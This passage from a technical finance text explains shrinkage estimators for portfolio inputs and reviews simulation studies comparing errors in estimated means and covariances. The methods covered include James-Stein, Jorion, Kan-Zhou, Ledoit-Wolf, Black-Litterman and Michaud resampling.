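If three uncorrelated assets each have the running example's standard deviation of 20% and ten years of data, each sample mean has an error variance of 20²/10 = 40 squared percentage points. If the sample means are 12%, 5% and −2%, their squares add up to 173. The multiplier is 1 − 40/173 = 0.77, and the estimates become 9.2%, 3.8% and −1.5%.

The sample means have a total expected squared error of 120. The James-Stein estimates reduce this to 102 if all three true means are 6%, and to 80 if all three are zero. The reduction is larger with more assets, and with ten assets whose true means are all 6%, the total falls by 40%, from 400 to 239. When the true means are very large compared with their errors, the reduction is tiny, but the James-Stein total is never higher than that of the sample means.

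Surprisingly, data on one asset can help to estimate the mean of an unrelated one. *Understanding Shrinkage Estimators* (Rasmusen, 2021) explains why, starting with a single mean μ. The best multiplier for its sample mean is μ²/(μ² + s²), where s² is the variance of the sample mean. This has the same form as the best Kelly multiplier and also depends on an unknown true value. The square of a single sample mean is too noisy to use as an estimate of μ². But with N assets, the squared sample means exceed the squared true means by Ns² in total, on average, and their sum is steadier than any one of them. Data on the other assets therefore helps to show how much of the overall spread is noise.

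The guarantee covers only the total error, so the estimate for a particular asset can get worse. Rasmusen shows that an estimator can shrink toward 17 or any other fixed number, not just zero. *Prior information* shows the same for portfolios, where shrinkage with a suitable intensity reduces the total squared error for any target. The size of the reduction depends on how far the target is from the true value. For a single mean and the best possible intensity, a target one standard error away halves the expected squared error, while a target three standard errors away reduces it by only 10%.

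The choice of target affects the portfolio. Shrinking all the means toward zero excess return multiplies them by the same number, which is fractional Kelly again. Shrinking them toward a common positive mean changes the differences between assets relative to their average, and so changes the mix.

### Jorion's common mean

Philippe Jorion adapted Stein's idea to portfolios in 1986. In the form that Kan and Zhou give, Jorion's Bayes-Stein estimate of the means is

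μ̂_BS = (1 − v)μ̂ + v μ̂_g **1**,

where **1** is a list of N ones and μ̂_g is the average excess return of the sample minimum-variance portfolio. This portfolio is the fully invested one with the lowest estimated variance, and its weights are proportional to Σ̂⁻¹**1**. Since the standard error of a mean is proportional to volatility, the least volatile portfolio also has the most precisely estimated mean. If all the assets had the same true mean, this would be the natural way to estimate it.

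The intensity v depends on how far apart the sample means are:

v = (N + 2) / [N + 2 + T(μ̂ − μ̂_g**1**)′Σ̂⁻¹(μ̂ − μ̂_g**1**)],

where Σ̂ uses the divisor T − N − 2. The last term in the denominator measures the scatter of the sample means in units of their own sampling error. When they scatter much more than chance would explain, v is small and the means stay nearly where they were.

Putting these means into the mean-variance rule gives the weights

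(1/γ)[(1 − v)Σ̂⁻¹μ̂ + v μ̂_g Σ̂⁻¹**1**].

The first part is a scaled-down plug-in portfolio, and the second is a holding of the minimum-variance portfolio. As v rises, the portfolio moves from the first toward the second. This makes sense because an investor who believes that all assets have the same mean can improve the portfolio only by reducing its variance.

Shrinking the means reduces the expected loss of growth in the error-maximization example, where ten uncorrelated assets all have a true mean of 6%. With known variances and a typical scatter of sample means after ten years, v is 0.57. The highest estimate falls from 15.7% to 10.2%, and the lowest rises from −3.7% to 1.8%. The Kelly position in the asset with the highest estimate falls from 3.9 to 2.5 times wealth, and the position in the one with the lowest rises from −0.9 to 0.5, so both are closer to the correct 1.5. The expected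 loss of growth falls from 50% a year to about 15%, of which 5 points come from error in the common mean.

Identical means are the best case for this method. If half the assets have a true mean of zero and the other half 12%, the expected loss is still 50% a year under the plug-in rule and about 31% with Jorion's means. Jorion's formula also shrinks conservatively, since in the example with identical true means it typically leaves more than 40% of the spurious differences in place.

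### Kan and Zhou's three funds

Jorion looked for better estimates of the means and arrived at a portfolio that mixes three funds: the riskless asset, the plug-in portfolio and the minimum-variance portfolio. Kan and Zhou start with these funds and look for the mixture with the highest expected certainty equivalent. If the parameters were known, an investor would need only the riskless asset and the best risky portfolio. When they are estimated, adding the minimum-variance portfolio helps because its errors are not perfectly correlated with those of the plug-in portfolio and its weights do not depend on estimated means.

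They write the weights as (1/γ)(cΣ̂⁻¹μ̂ + dΣ̂⁻¹**1**) and find the best c and d:

c = c₃ × ψ²/(ψ² + N/T),  d = c₃ × μ_g × (N/T)/(ψ² + N/T).

Here c₃ is the correction for errors in the covariance matrix from the previous section, and μ_g is the true mean of the minimum-variance portfolio. The part of the squared Sharpe ratio that comes from differences between the assets' means is ψ², which equals θ² minus the squared Sharpe ratio of the minimum-variance portfolio. Apart from c₃, the formula again shrinks the means toward a common value, with intensity N/(N + Tψ²).

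If the minimum-variance portfolio accounts for half of θ² in the earlier example of ten assets with a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.2, then ψ² is 0.02. With 60 months of data, the best shrinkage intensity is 89%, which leaves the sample means a weight of 11%. The next table uses Kan and Zhou's formulas to show the expected certainty equivalent as a percentage of what an investor with perfect knowledge could attain.

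| Months of data | Plug-in portfolio at the best size | Best mixture of three funds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 16% | 45% |
| 120 | 29% | 54% |
| 240 | 47% | 63% |
| 480 | 64% | 73% |

Both columns use the true constants in the formulas, but in practice the investor doesn't know ψ² and μ_g. The sample estimate of ψ² is as badly biased as the sample Sharpe ratio. In this example it averages 0.21 after 60 months, ten times the true value, and using it would cut the intensity from 89% to about 45%. Kan and Zhou correct the sample estimate the same way they correct θ̂², but some of the gain is still lost.

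The rule holds some of the minimum-variance portfolio unless μ_g is zero. It also holds some of the plug-in portfolio if the assets' means differ, so an investor who completely ignores the sample means does worse than one who follows the rule, at least if the constants are known.

### Shrinking the covariance matrix

The sample eigenvalues that distort the optimizer's weights are too spread out because the largest and smallest correspond to the combinations of assets that were most and least volatile in the data, partly by chance.

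Ledoit and Wolf (2004), in *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices*, measure the excess exactly. Let m be the average of the true eigenvalues, α² their average squared distance from m, and β² the expected squared error of the sample matrix, divided by the number of assets. The expected spread of the sample eigenvalues around m is then

δ² = α² + β².

All the excess spread is therefore estimation error. The best mixture of the sample matrix with the identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, is

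Σ* = (β²/δ²) mI + (α²/δ²) Σ̂.

The target mI treats all assets as uncorrelated and equally volatile. It is badly biased but, unlike the unbiased sample matrix, has no random error. The formula moves every eigenvalue the same proportion of the way toward m, β²/δ². Shrinkage reduces the expected squared error by that same proportion, so an investor whose sample matrix is already accurate should shrink it only a little and will gain little. The formula contains unknown quantities, but Ledoit and Wolf show how to estimate them from the data without assuming normal returns. The resulting matrix is invertible even when there are more assets than observations.

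An example with two assets shows how this affects a portfolio. Each asset has a standard deviation of 20%, their estimated means are 6% and 5%, and their sample correlation is 0.98. The plug-in Kelly investor holds 6.9 times wealth in the first asset and shorts 5.6 times wealth of the second. Because the correlation is so high, a portfolio long one asset and short the other in equal amounts seems to have a standard deviation of only 4%, so the one-percentage-point difference in means looks like a nearly safe profit.

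With a weight of 10% on the target, the correlation falls from 0.98 to 0.88, while both variances stay the same because they already equal their average. The estimated standard deviation of the long-short portfolio rises to 9.7%, and the positions shrink to 1.8 and −0.3. Shrinkage therefore removes most of the bet on the difference between the two assets but barely changes the bet on their average, since the net amount invested only rises from 1.4 to 1.5 times wealth.

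If the true correlation is 0.9 and both true means are 6%, the attainable excess growth is 4.7% a year. The plug-in positions lose 11% a year, and the shrunken ones earn 4.3%. A correlation error this large would be unusual for any one pair of assets, but a hundred stocks form 4,950 pairs, and the optimizer takes its largest positions in the pairs with the most extreme estimates.

### Better targets and nonlinear shrinkage

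The identity matrix describes stocks poorly because they mostly rise and fall together. Ledoit and Wolf want a target with few free parameters that still captures the main features of the assets. *Improved estimation of the covariance matrix of stock returns* (Ledoit and Wolf, 2003) uses a target in which stocks are correlated only through their exposure to the market. *Honey, I Shrunk the Sample Covariance Matrix* (Ledoit and Wolf, 2003) proposes a target that is easier to compute, which keeps each stock's sample variance and gives every pair the average sample correlation. The estimate is δF + (1 − δ)Σ̂, where F is the target and δ, now a weight between 0 and 1, minimizes the expected distance from the true matrix.

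The benefit of shrinkage depends on the target. If a hundred stocks have equal variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.3 between every pair, their true covariance matrix has one eigenvalue of 30.7, which reflects the market as a whole, and 99 eigenvalues of 0.7. With 600 observations and normal returns, sampling error spreads those 99 between about 0.25 and 1.4. Shrinking toward the identity matrix barely narrows this range, because the market eigenvalue makes the true spread α² so large that the best intensity is only 2%. The smallest eigenvalue rises from 0.25 to 0.26, and the optimizer would still take positions almost three times too large in the corresponding combination of stocks. With the constant-correlation target, which matches the true matrix exactly in this example, the best intensity is close to 100%.

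Nonlinear shrinkage deals with this problem without a detailed target. Ledoit and Wolf's *Nonlinear Shrinkage Estimation of Large-Dimensional Covariance Matrices* lets the correction differ from one eigenvalue to another, so the market eigenvalue no longer determines how far the small ones move. *Shrinkage Estimators for Mean and Covariance* (Yadav, Sharma and Mehra, 2026) describes later versions. One pulls each eigenvalue toward others nearby, which would gather the 99 small eigenvalues in the example around 0.7. Another shrinks the inverse eigenvalues, which the optimizer uses. These methods need enough assets to reveal the pattern of the eigenvalues, so they help little when an investor has only a handful.

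They also keep the sample eigenvectors, the weights that define each combination of assets, which contain errors too. Ledoit and Wolf point out that the true variances of these combinations are even closer together than the true eigenvalues. The estimated eigenvalues should therefore be less spread out than the true ones, to compensate for the errors in the eigenvectors.

Goldberg, Papanicolaou and Shkolnik (2017), in *The Dispersion Bias*, correct an eigenvector. They study minimum-variance portfolios of many stocks with few observations, in a model where one market factor drives all correlations. The first eigenvector contains each stock's exposure to that factor, and the estimated exposures are too widely dispersed. The optimizer then buys stocks whose exposure looks low and shorts those whose exposure looks high. Goldberg and colleagues move the estimated exposures toward equality, a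 more formal version of adjustments practitioners have made since the 1970s. In their setting, error in the largest eigenvalue does not affect the portfolio's performance when the number of stocks is large. This is consistent with the case for correcting small eigenvalues, because their factor model has already replaced the sample's small eigenvalues with a simpler structure.

### A ban on short sales

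Many funds are not allowed to sell short, and many investors adopt this restriction voluntarily because it makes optimized portfolios look more sensible. In theory, it should increase risk, because when one factor drives most stocks, the portfolio with the lowest true variance can contain large short positions, as Richard Green and Burton Hollifield argued in 1992. Jagannathan and Ma (2003), in *Risk Reduction in Large Portfolios*, explain that the ban can still reduce risk because it has the same effect as changing the covariance matrix.

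Consider an investor who minimizes w′Σ̂w/2 with weights that add up to 1 and may not be negative. At the best permitted portfolio,

Σ̂w = λ₀**1** + λ,

where λ₀ is the portfolio's variance and λ lists a number for each asset. That number is zero for every asset the investor holds and positive for every asset the investor would like to short. Now define the adjusted matrix

Σ̃ = Σ̂ − (λ**1**′ + **1**λ′).

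Multiplying Σ̃ by w gives λ₀**1**, because the weights add up to 1 and λ′w is zero. This is the condition for w to be the minimum-variance portfolio of Σ̃ when short selling is allowed. Banning short selling therefore works like reducing the variances and covariances of the assets the investor wanted to short.

For example, if one asset has a standard deviation of 15%, another has 25%, and their correlation is 0.9, the minimum-variance portfolio holds 164% of wealth in the first and −64% in the second. It holds only the first when short selling is banned. An investor who can sell short would choose that same portfolio after lowering the second asset's standard deviation to 20% and the correlation to 0.75.

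Assets that an optimizer would short tend to have high estimated covariances with the rest, and the highest estimates are the most likely to be too high. Banning short sales has the effect of lowering these estimates, so it tends to correct errors in the right direction. A ceiling on each weight has the opposite effect on the assets it restricts, raising covariance estimates that are likely to be too low.

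However, a ban on short sales does not adjust to the quality of the data. The optimal shrinkage intensity falls toward zero as the sample grows, but the ban keeps changing the portfolio even if the short positions it removes are correct. Ledoit and Wolf therefore recommend shrinking the covariance matrix explicitly, even for investors who cannot sell short.

### Planning for the worst plausible means

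Robust optimization looks like a different approach. The investor picks a set of plausible means and chooses the portfolio with the best result under the worst of them. Wang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Portfolio Selection by Joint Estimation-Robustness Optimization with the Return and Risk Constraints*, use an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere around the sample means. It contains every μ for which

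(μ − μ̂)′Σ̂⁻¹(μ − μ̂) ≤ ε².

The stretching allows larger errors for more volatile combinations of assets. For a portfolio w with estimated standard deviation s = √(w′Σ̂w), the lowest mean in the set is w′μ̂ − εs. A mean-variance investor who plans for it therefore maximizes

w′μ̂ − εs − (γ/2)s².

Among all portfolios with standard deviation s, the plug-in mix has the highest estimated mean, θ̂s. The problem thus reduces to choosing s to maximize (θ̂ − ε)s − (γ/2)s². If θ̂ is greater than ε, the answer is s = (θ̂ − ε)/γ, and otherwise it is zero. The plug-in rule would choose s = θ̂/γ, so the robust investor multiplies every plug-in position by

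1 − ε/θ̂, or by zero if this is negative.

The method leaves the mix unchanged and amounts to fractional Kelly with a cutoff. Its multiplier rises with the estimated Sharpe ratio, as the James-Stein multiplier does, but it can shrink the position much more. In the running example with ten years of data, a 95% confidence set has ε = 1.96/√10 = 0.62. The investor buys nothing until the estimated mean exceeds 12.4%, which happens in about one sample in six when the true mean is 6%. Even at an estimated mean of 16%, the multiplier is only 0.23, whereas a constant multiplier of 0.47 maximizes expected growth in this example.

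Kan and Zhou discuss a rule of this kind that Lorenzo Garlappi, Raman Uppal and Tan Wang proposed in 2007. They set its cutoff so that an investor would hold no risky assets 99% of the time if the true Sharpe ratio were zero. With ten assets and 60 months of data, the estimated monthly Sharpe ratio must exceed about 0.73 before the investor buys any risky assets. It averages 0.49 in the ten-asset example, so the investor almost always holds only the riskless asset. Kan and Zhou add that the rule suits an investor who dislikes uncertainty itself, rather than one who wants to maximize the average certainty equivalent.

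Robust optimization does change the mix of risky assets when the investor cannot hold the riskless asset. The εs term then acts like an increase of ε/s in risk aversion and moves the portfolio toward the minimum-variance portfolio, much as Jorion's estimator does.

Critics object that the investor has to choose the size of the set in advance. Wang and colleagues study a method in which the investor instead chooses targets for return and risk, and the set is made as large as possible while the portfolio still meets those targets under every mean in it. They prove that, when the only other condition is that the weights add up to 1, the resulting portfolio lies on the ordinary efficient frontier calculated from the sample estimates. The investor could therefore have found it by choosing a different point on that frontier.

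Hu allows for error in the whole distribution of returns, not just the means. The investor then plans for the worst distribution within a given distance of the past data, and must choose that distance too.

### The market as a target

A common mean is a crude target for assets as different as government bonds and small companies' shares. In 1990, Fischer Black and Robert Litterman proposed a target that lets means differ across assets and doesn't require estimating them from past returns. *Mean–Variance Portfolio Optimization When Means and Covariances Are Unknown* (Lai, Xing and Chen, 2011) describes the method as shrinking the investor's own estimates toward the means implied by the market.

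The method runs the mean-variance rule backwards. If the average investor has risk aversion γ_m and holds the market portfolio w_m because it is optimal, then the means must be

π = γ_m Σw_m.

The formula uses a covariance matrix and the market values of the assets, which are both much easier to obtain than accurate means. An investor who accepts π and has the same risk aversion holds the market portfolio.

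Investors who disagree with the market state their views as expected returns q on certain combinations of assets, listed in the rows of a matrix P. Another matrix, Ω, contains the variance of the error in each view. The uncertainty about the market's means is τΣ, where τ is a small number. The combined estimate weights the two sources by their precision:

μ̂_BL = [(τΣ)⁻¹ + P′Ω⁻¹P]⁻¹ [(τΣ)⁻¹π + P′Ω⁻¹q].

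Suppose a market consists of two equally large assets, each with a standard deviation of 20%, and a correlation of 0.9. With a risk aversion of 2, the implied mean return of each is 7.6%. An investor with the same risk aversion believes that the first asset will beat the second by one percentage point a year. If the investor treats this view as certain, they would hold 112% of their wealth in the first asset and −12% in the second. If they consider the view as uncertain as the market's estimate of the difference, the combined estimate is half a point and the weights are 81% and 19%.

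The method keeps the portfolio close to the market wherever the investor has no view. The investor must still judge how reliable each view is, and setting Ω too low will again lead to extreme bets. The target π also assumes that the market portfolio is optimal for the average investor. If it is not, π will be biased, though it may still be closer to the true means than sample means from ten or twenty years of returns.

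### The belief in the target

Each of these methods can seem to add an opinion to a calculation that should be neutral. Jorion's target suggests that assets have similar means, and Black and Litterman's suggests that market prices are roughly right, but the investor may believe neither.

Stein's result partly answers this objection, because shrinkage can reduce total error even when the target is wrong. The plug-in rule isn't neutral either, since using it amounts to accepting the diffuse prior. *Portfolio Selection and Asset Pricing Models* (Pastor, 2000) makes the prior belief explicit by basing it on finance theory. Investors state how much they trust a theory of asset prices, and their trust affects how far the data move the estimates away from it.

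But shrinking toward a poor target can worsen the estimates that matter most. Suppose nine of ten uncorrelated assets have a true mean of 2% and the tenth has a true mean of 20%. With ten years of data and known variances, Jorion's method greatly reduces the total squared error. For the tenth asset, however, the typical error rises from 6.3 to about 8 percentage points, because the method removes part of the asset's real advantage along with the noise. An investor with good reason to think one asset is different should not group it with the others. Similarly, Ledoit and Wolf warn that their constant-correlation target for covariances is unsuitable for a mixture of stocks and bonds.

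### Statistical error and investor utility

Stein's theorem and Ledoit and Wolf's formulas minimize squared errors in the estimates, but an investor cares about the portfolio's certainty equivalent, and these aims can conflict. If a true eigenvalue is 30 and the estimate is 31, the squared error is 1, and the corresponding position is 3% too small. If the true eigenvalue is 0.1 and the estimate is 0.05, the squared error is 0.0025, but the position is twice as large as it should be. A method that minimizes squared error in the covariance matrix gives far more weight to the first error. Lai and colleagues point out that, in general, a good estimate of Σ need not have a good inverse.

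Sometimes the two aims lead to the same answer. Kan and Zhou note that their multiplier c₃ also follows from a purely statistical criterion for estimating Σ⁻¹ that L. R. Haff studied in 1979. Jorion's formula weights errors in the means by Σ⁻¹, as the growth loss does, so it comes close to the three-fund rule and differs from it mainly in the constants.

Besides the choice of criterion, Lai and colleagues object to putting even the best estimates into a formula derived for known parameters, because uncertainty about μ and Σ is part of the risk the investor takes. They therefore take a Bayesian approach and penalize the total variance of the next return, including the part that comes from not knowing the parameters. Much of the effect still comes from the prior, since under a diffuse prior this extra variance barely changes the position.

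## Simulations with known true parameters

Exact formulas for the expected loss from estimation error exist only for simple rules, and most assume normal returns. For example, if an investor cannot sell short, simulation is usually the only practical way to calculate the expected loss. The researcher chooses the true means and covariances, draws an artificial history of returns from them, and shows an imaginary investor only that history. The investor estimates the inputs and chooses a portfolio, which the researcher scores using the true parameters. Repeating this thousands of times gives the average loss and its spread. *Equity Optimization Issues V* (Michaud and Michaud, 2005) compares the researcher to a referee who knows the true values but keeps them secret.

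In a simulation, researchers can find the cause of a loss by, for example, giving the investor the true covariances but only estimated means, which is impossible with real data. *When the Benchmark Is the Decision* (2026) splits the performance gap between two portfolios into components, one of which is the difference in weights multiplied by the error in the estimated means. Researchers can isolate this component in a simulation but not with real returns. They can also use simulations to identify problems that estimation error does not cause. *Beyond De Prado and Cotton* (2026) tests a method that builds portfolios by repeatedly splitting the assets into groups. Its weights pointed away from the true optimum in 48% of trials with 60 observations and in 45% with 1,000, so the method itself was the problem and more data would not fix it.

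The main weakness of these simulations is that the researcher chooses the true parameters. Many researchers use sample estimates from real stocks as the true values, so differences that arose by chance in the sample become real differences between the simulated assets. Even if 20 stocks all had zero expected excess returns, the best portfolio computed from ten years of monthly data would have an average squared Sharpe ratio equivalent to an annual Sharpe ratio of about 1.6. An optimizer therefore has far more to gain in a simulated market built on such estimates than in the real one. The simulated returns also tend to be normal and independent, with a distribution that never changes.

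### True, estimated and actual frontiers

Jobson and Korkie ran some of the first such experiments around 1980. According to Michaud and Michaud, Jobson and Korkie's 1981 study found that unconstrained mean-variance portfolios had little or no investment value on average, and that equal weighting did far better. Frost and Savarino used a similar design in 1988 and found that banning short sales substantially improved the optimized portfolios.

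Broadie measured how quickly such portfolios improve with more data. His five securities have true mean returns of 0.6%, 1.0%, 1.4%, 1.8% and 2.2% a month, standard deviations of 8% to 10%, and correlations of 0.3. The investor puts all wealth into them and cannot sell short. Broadie compares three versions of the efficient frontier, the curve of portfolios with the highest mean for each level of risk. The true frontier is calculated from the true parameters and the estimated frontier from the sample estimates. The actual frontier consists of the true means and risks of the portfolios on the estimated frontier.

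In one trial with 24 months of data, the third security's estimated mean return was 4.2% a month, but its true mean was 1.4%. The estimated frontier therefore ended in a portfolio that held only this security. That portfolio had the lowest true mean return on the actual frontier, while the best security had a true mean of 2.2%.

Broadie then ran 10,000 trials for each length of record. The next table shows the typical distance, in percentage points a month, between the investor's actual portfolio and the best possible one. Broadie's penalty on variance, t, is half the risk aversion γ.

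| Months of data | γ = 2: error in mean | γ = 2: error in standard deviation | Minimum variance: error in mean | Minimum variance: error in standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 | 0.56 | 1.25 | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| 120 | 0.34 | 1.01 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 360 | 0.19 | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 600 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The minimum-variance portfolio doesn't require estimated means, and ten years of data bring it close to its target. An investor with γ = 2 needs 30 years of data to bring the error in the mean below 0.2 points, and the means on the true frontier span only about 0.9 points.

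These distances can exaggerate the harm. Broadie notes that the frontier and the investor's indifference curve, which joins equally attractive portfolios, are both nearly straight around the optimum, so a portfolio can be far from the optimum and still be almost as good. A Kelly investor (γ = 1) who mistakenly held the best portfolio for γ = 2 would have a standard deviation 0.67 points too low, but would lose only about 0.03 points of growth a month.

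The estimated frontier also overstates returns, and the error grows with the number of securities. Broadie gave the investor 48 months of data and estimates of the means with half the usual error. With γ = 2, the chosen portfolio's estimated mean return was still too high by 4.7 percentage points a year with five securities and by 10.6 points with 40. No portfolio of these securities can earn more than 26.4% a year on average.

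An investor who doesn't know the true parameters can still estimate this bias by running the same simulation with the sample estimates in their place. In Broadie's example with five securities, the correction lowers one portfolio's estimated mean from 25.0% to 20.3% a year and raises its estimated standard deviation from 24.2% to 25.1%. The correction is imperfect because the sample estimates contain errors.

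### Errors in means against errors in covariances

Broadie also improved one type of input at a time. For γ = 2 and 48 months of data, halving the errors in the estimated means reduced the error in the portfolio's mean from 0.48 to 0.28 points a month. Halving the errors in either the standard deviations or the correlations reduced it only to 0.47. For the minimum-variance portfolio, more accurate estimates of the standard deviations helped, but more accurate estimates of the means made no difference.

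*The Effect of Errors in Means, Variances, and Covariances* (Chopra and Ziemba, 2011; first published in 1993) is the best-known comparison. Chopra and Ziemba took ten stocks from the Dow Jones index and treated the sample means, variances and covariances as the true values. They multiplied each mean by 1 + kz, where z is a random draw from a standard normal distribution and k, between 0.05 and 0.20, sets the size of the errors. They then found the best portfolio without short sales for the altered means and calculated, using the true values, what fraction of the optimal portfolio's certainty equivalent it lost. They repeated this 100 times, and did the same for the variances and the covariances.

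For a typical institutional investor, with a risk aversion of about 4, errors in means cause about 11 times as much loss as equally large errors in variances, which cause about twice as much loss as errors in covariances. The ratio of the loss from errors in means to the loss from errors in variances was about 3 at a risk aversion of 8 and about 21 at 2.7.

The ratio depends on risk aversion because these investors hold no riskless asset. An error in the means shifts their weights by an amount proportional to 1/γ. The loss is γ/2 times the square of that shift, so it falls as 1/γ. An error in the variances shifts a cautious investor's weights by roughly the same amount at any γ, so the loss grows with γ. The ratio of the two losses should therefore fall roughly as 1/γ², and lowering γ from 8 to 4 should about quadruple it. For an investor who can also hold a riskless asset, Kan and Zhou's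 percentage losses are the same at every γ.

Chopra and Ziemba gave all the inputs the same percentage errors, but these errors differ when the inputs are estimated from real returns. With ten years of monthly returns, the error is 13% for the running example's variance and 105% for its mean. The loss from a small error is proportional to the square of the error, so with few assets the ratio of 11 probably understates the importance of the means.

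*The Impact of Estimation Error on Portfolio Selection* (Bengtsson, 2003) repeated the experiment with 30 Dow stocks, 10,000 draws and a slightly different model of returns and preferences. Without short sales, the loss from errors in means was never more than 0.15%, whereas Chopra and Ziemba had reported several percent. Bengtsson attributes the difference to a mistake in their paper. But he measures losses as a percentage of the investor's wealth after one month, and 0.15% a month is 1.8% a year, which most investors would not consider small.

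Bengtsson's ratios are more informative because they do not depend on this choice of unit. With γ = 5, errors of 10% and no short selling, errors in means caused a loss 7.6 times as large as errors in the whole covariance matrix did. The ratio fell to 1.3 when the investor could short each stock by up to 10% of wealth. When the limit was 50%, covariance errors caused the larger loss even for γ = 3.

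He also tried more realistic errors, which he estimated at an average of 61% for the means, 7% for the variances and 14% for the covariances. Without short sales, errors in means always caused larger losses. With short positions of up to 10%, errors in means and covariances caused about equal losses for γ = 10 when he halved all the errors, and errors in covariances caused about five times as much loss as errors in means for γ = 25. His 7% for the variances is about half of what √(2/n) gives for ten years of monthly data, so these results may understate the losses from errors in variances.

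Michaud and Michaud reject Chopra and Ziemba's conclusion altogether, calling the study an in-sample exercise that never measures how portfolios built from erroneous inputs perform. This criticism seems wrong, since Chopra and Ziemba's method, as Bengtsson describes it, evaluates those portfolios using the true parameters. A better objection is that independent errors in each entry of a covariance matrix do not behave like sampling errors, which make some combinations of assets look almost riskless.

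The Michauds also argue that the number of covariances grows with the square of the number of assets, while the number of means grows only in proportion to it. They cite 1996 simulations by Jorion in which errors in covariances were often more damaging than errors in means. The number of assets relative to the number of observations matters more than the number of inputs, because one covariance among thousands has little effect on the portfolio. The Michauds note that commercial risk models typically use 60 months of returns, even for portfolios of 500 stocks.

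In *Does Portfolio Optimization Beat Splitting Evenly?*, a self-published study from a Los Angeles school, Erlikhman and Erlikhman (2026) tested the effect of replacing true inputs with estimated ones. They simulated 300 markets of ten stocks with realistic volatilities and correlations. The investor re-estimates the inputs every month from the last ten years of returns. The table shows average annual out-of-sample Sharpe ratios.

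| Means | Covariances | Sharpe ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True | True | 1.03 |
| True | Estimated | 0.95 |
| Estimated | True | 0.65 |
| Estimated | Estimated | 0.58 |
| Equal weighting | | 0.72 |

Estimating the covariances lowers the Sharpe ratio only slightly here, while estimating the means lowers it by more than a third. Kan and Zhou's formulas give the same ranking, with a loss of 14% of the attainable certainty equivalent from estimating the covariances and 94% from estimating the means.

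The comparison with equal weighting is less reliable. Erlikhman and Erlikhman divide the optimized weights by their sum so that they add up to 1. Noise sometimes brings that sum close to zero, which produces enormous positions and probably explains much of the 385% annual volatility in their main experiment. With known covariances and no rescaling, the optimized portfolio's expected Sharpe ratio would be a little above 0.7, about the same as for equal weighting.

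In the same study, covariance errors became serious with 50 assets and 60 months of data. The plug-in portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 0.01, and Ledoit and Wolf's shrinkage of the covariance matrix raised it to 0.33 without changing the estimated means. Shrinkage also raised the minimum-variance portfolio's Sharpe ratio from 0.33 to 0.63. With ten assets and ten years of data, the same shrinkage made almost no difference.

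*The Decision Geometry of Covariance Estimation for the Global Minimum-Variance Portfolio* still describes it as a central finding of this literature that errors in means do more damage than errors in covariances. The simulations support this for investors with few assets, long or frequent records, moderate risk aversion and no short sales. Covariance errors can do more damage when the assets are nearly as numerous as the observations, when the investor can take large short positions, or when a very cautious investor has to be fully invested. According to *The Relative Impact of Errors in Means and Covariances for Portfolio Optimization*, equity investors who can improve only one set of forecasts should choose returns, but the relative importance of the forecasts changes when investors have little skill at forecasting returns.

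### A shrunken mean against a true covariance matrix

Rising and Wyner designed their simulation to explain why fractional Kelly works in practice. In each of 1,000 trials with 25 randomly chosen S&P 500 stocks, they compared two investors. One shrank the sample means toward the riskless rate and used the sample covariance matrix. The other used the unshrunken sample means but knew the true covariance matrix. Rising and Wyner measured how much growth each investor lost compared with the true Kelly portfolio. They show the results only in a scatter plot, but report that the investor with the shrunken means did far better.

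The investors are scored only on growth, so a preference for lower risk cannot explain this advantage. But the first investor was in effect betting fractional Kelly, so the test compares the benefit of a smaller position with the benefit of knowing the covariances. With only 25 stocks and daily returns, a few years of data give a fairly accurate covariance matrix, and knowing the true one probably helped little. The result would be less predictable with 500 stocks.

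### Averaging over resampled histories

Richard Michaud, who made the case against "error maximization," proposed a remedy in 1998 that uses simulation to build the portfolio itself. As Michaud and Michaud (2007) describe it in *Estimation Error and Portfolio Optimization*, the investor treats the sample estimates as true, draws an artificial history from them, re-estimates the inputs from it and computes a new efficient frontier. After many repetitions, the investor averages the weights of corresponding portfolios, such as those that are best for a given risk aversion.

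Suppose an investor who wants the highest return can hold two uncorrelated assets, each with a standard deviation of 20%. Ten years of data give estimated means of 12% and 6%. Ordinary optimization without short sales puts everything into the first asset. But the second has the higher mean in about a quarter of the artificial histories, so the resampled portfolio holds about 75% of the first and 25% of the second. If the true means are equal, the resampled portfolio has the same expected return as the undiversified one, with a standard deviation of 16% instead of 20%.

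This benefit depends on the ban on short sales or a similar limit. Without such a limit, the average of the resampled plug-in weights is a multiple of the original weights, so the mix of assets stays the same. The Michauds accept that resampling does not improve unconstrained optimization.

They tested the method with 20 large American stocks. They treated estimates from 1997 to 2006 as the true parameters, and each simulated history contained ten years of monthly returns. On average, resampled portfolios earned about the same return as ordinary optimized ones with less risk. In 2003, Markowitz and Nilufer Usmen compared resampling with ordinary optimization based on Bayesian estimates. To their surprise, resampling did better in all 30 tests.

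Markowitz and Usmen tested a weak form of Bayesian estimation, because they used a diffuse prior, which hardly shrinks the means. Campbell Harvey and colleagues later ran their own tests and disputed the result. The Michauds reply that Harvey and colleagues used an inferior version of resampling and that one of their tests was really in sample. The Michauds also dismiss a study by Knight and Satchell, which found no benefit from resampling, on the grounds that it considered only unconstrained portfolios.

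The Michauds have a commercial interest in the outcome, since they hold patents on the method and their firm, New Frontier Advisors, is its exclusive licensee. They also concede that resampling cannot win in every simulation, and they require the artificial market to "make financial sense," which leaves the researcher considerable freedom. Resampling most likely succeeds because it diversifies. As the artificial histories get shorter, the resampled portfolio moves toward equal or benchmark weights, much as it would under strong shrinkage. A fairer test would compare it with a portfolio that has substantially shrunken means and the same ban on short sales, but neither the Michauds nor Markowitz and Usmen included one in these tests.

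### Hedging misestimated parameters with options

In *Tackling estimation risk in Kelly investing using options*, Lillo, Mazzarisi and Tsaknaki (2025) try to hedge estimation error instead of reducing it. In their market, a stock's price is multiplied or divided by u each period, with equal probability, and a bond returns 5%. A Kelly investor who believes that u is 2 holds 40% of wealth in the stock. If u is really 1.5, the correct share is 20%, and the wealth of an investor who holds 40% grows no faster than the bond.

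The investor can also trade put options, which give their owner the right to sell the stock at a fixed price. If the investor's parameters are correct, options add nothing, because some mixture of stock and bond has the same payoff. If u is wrong, a portfolio that buys puts will gain when price moves are larger than expected, and one that sells puts will gain when they are smaller. Lillo and his co-authors divide the starting wealth between these two portfolios.

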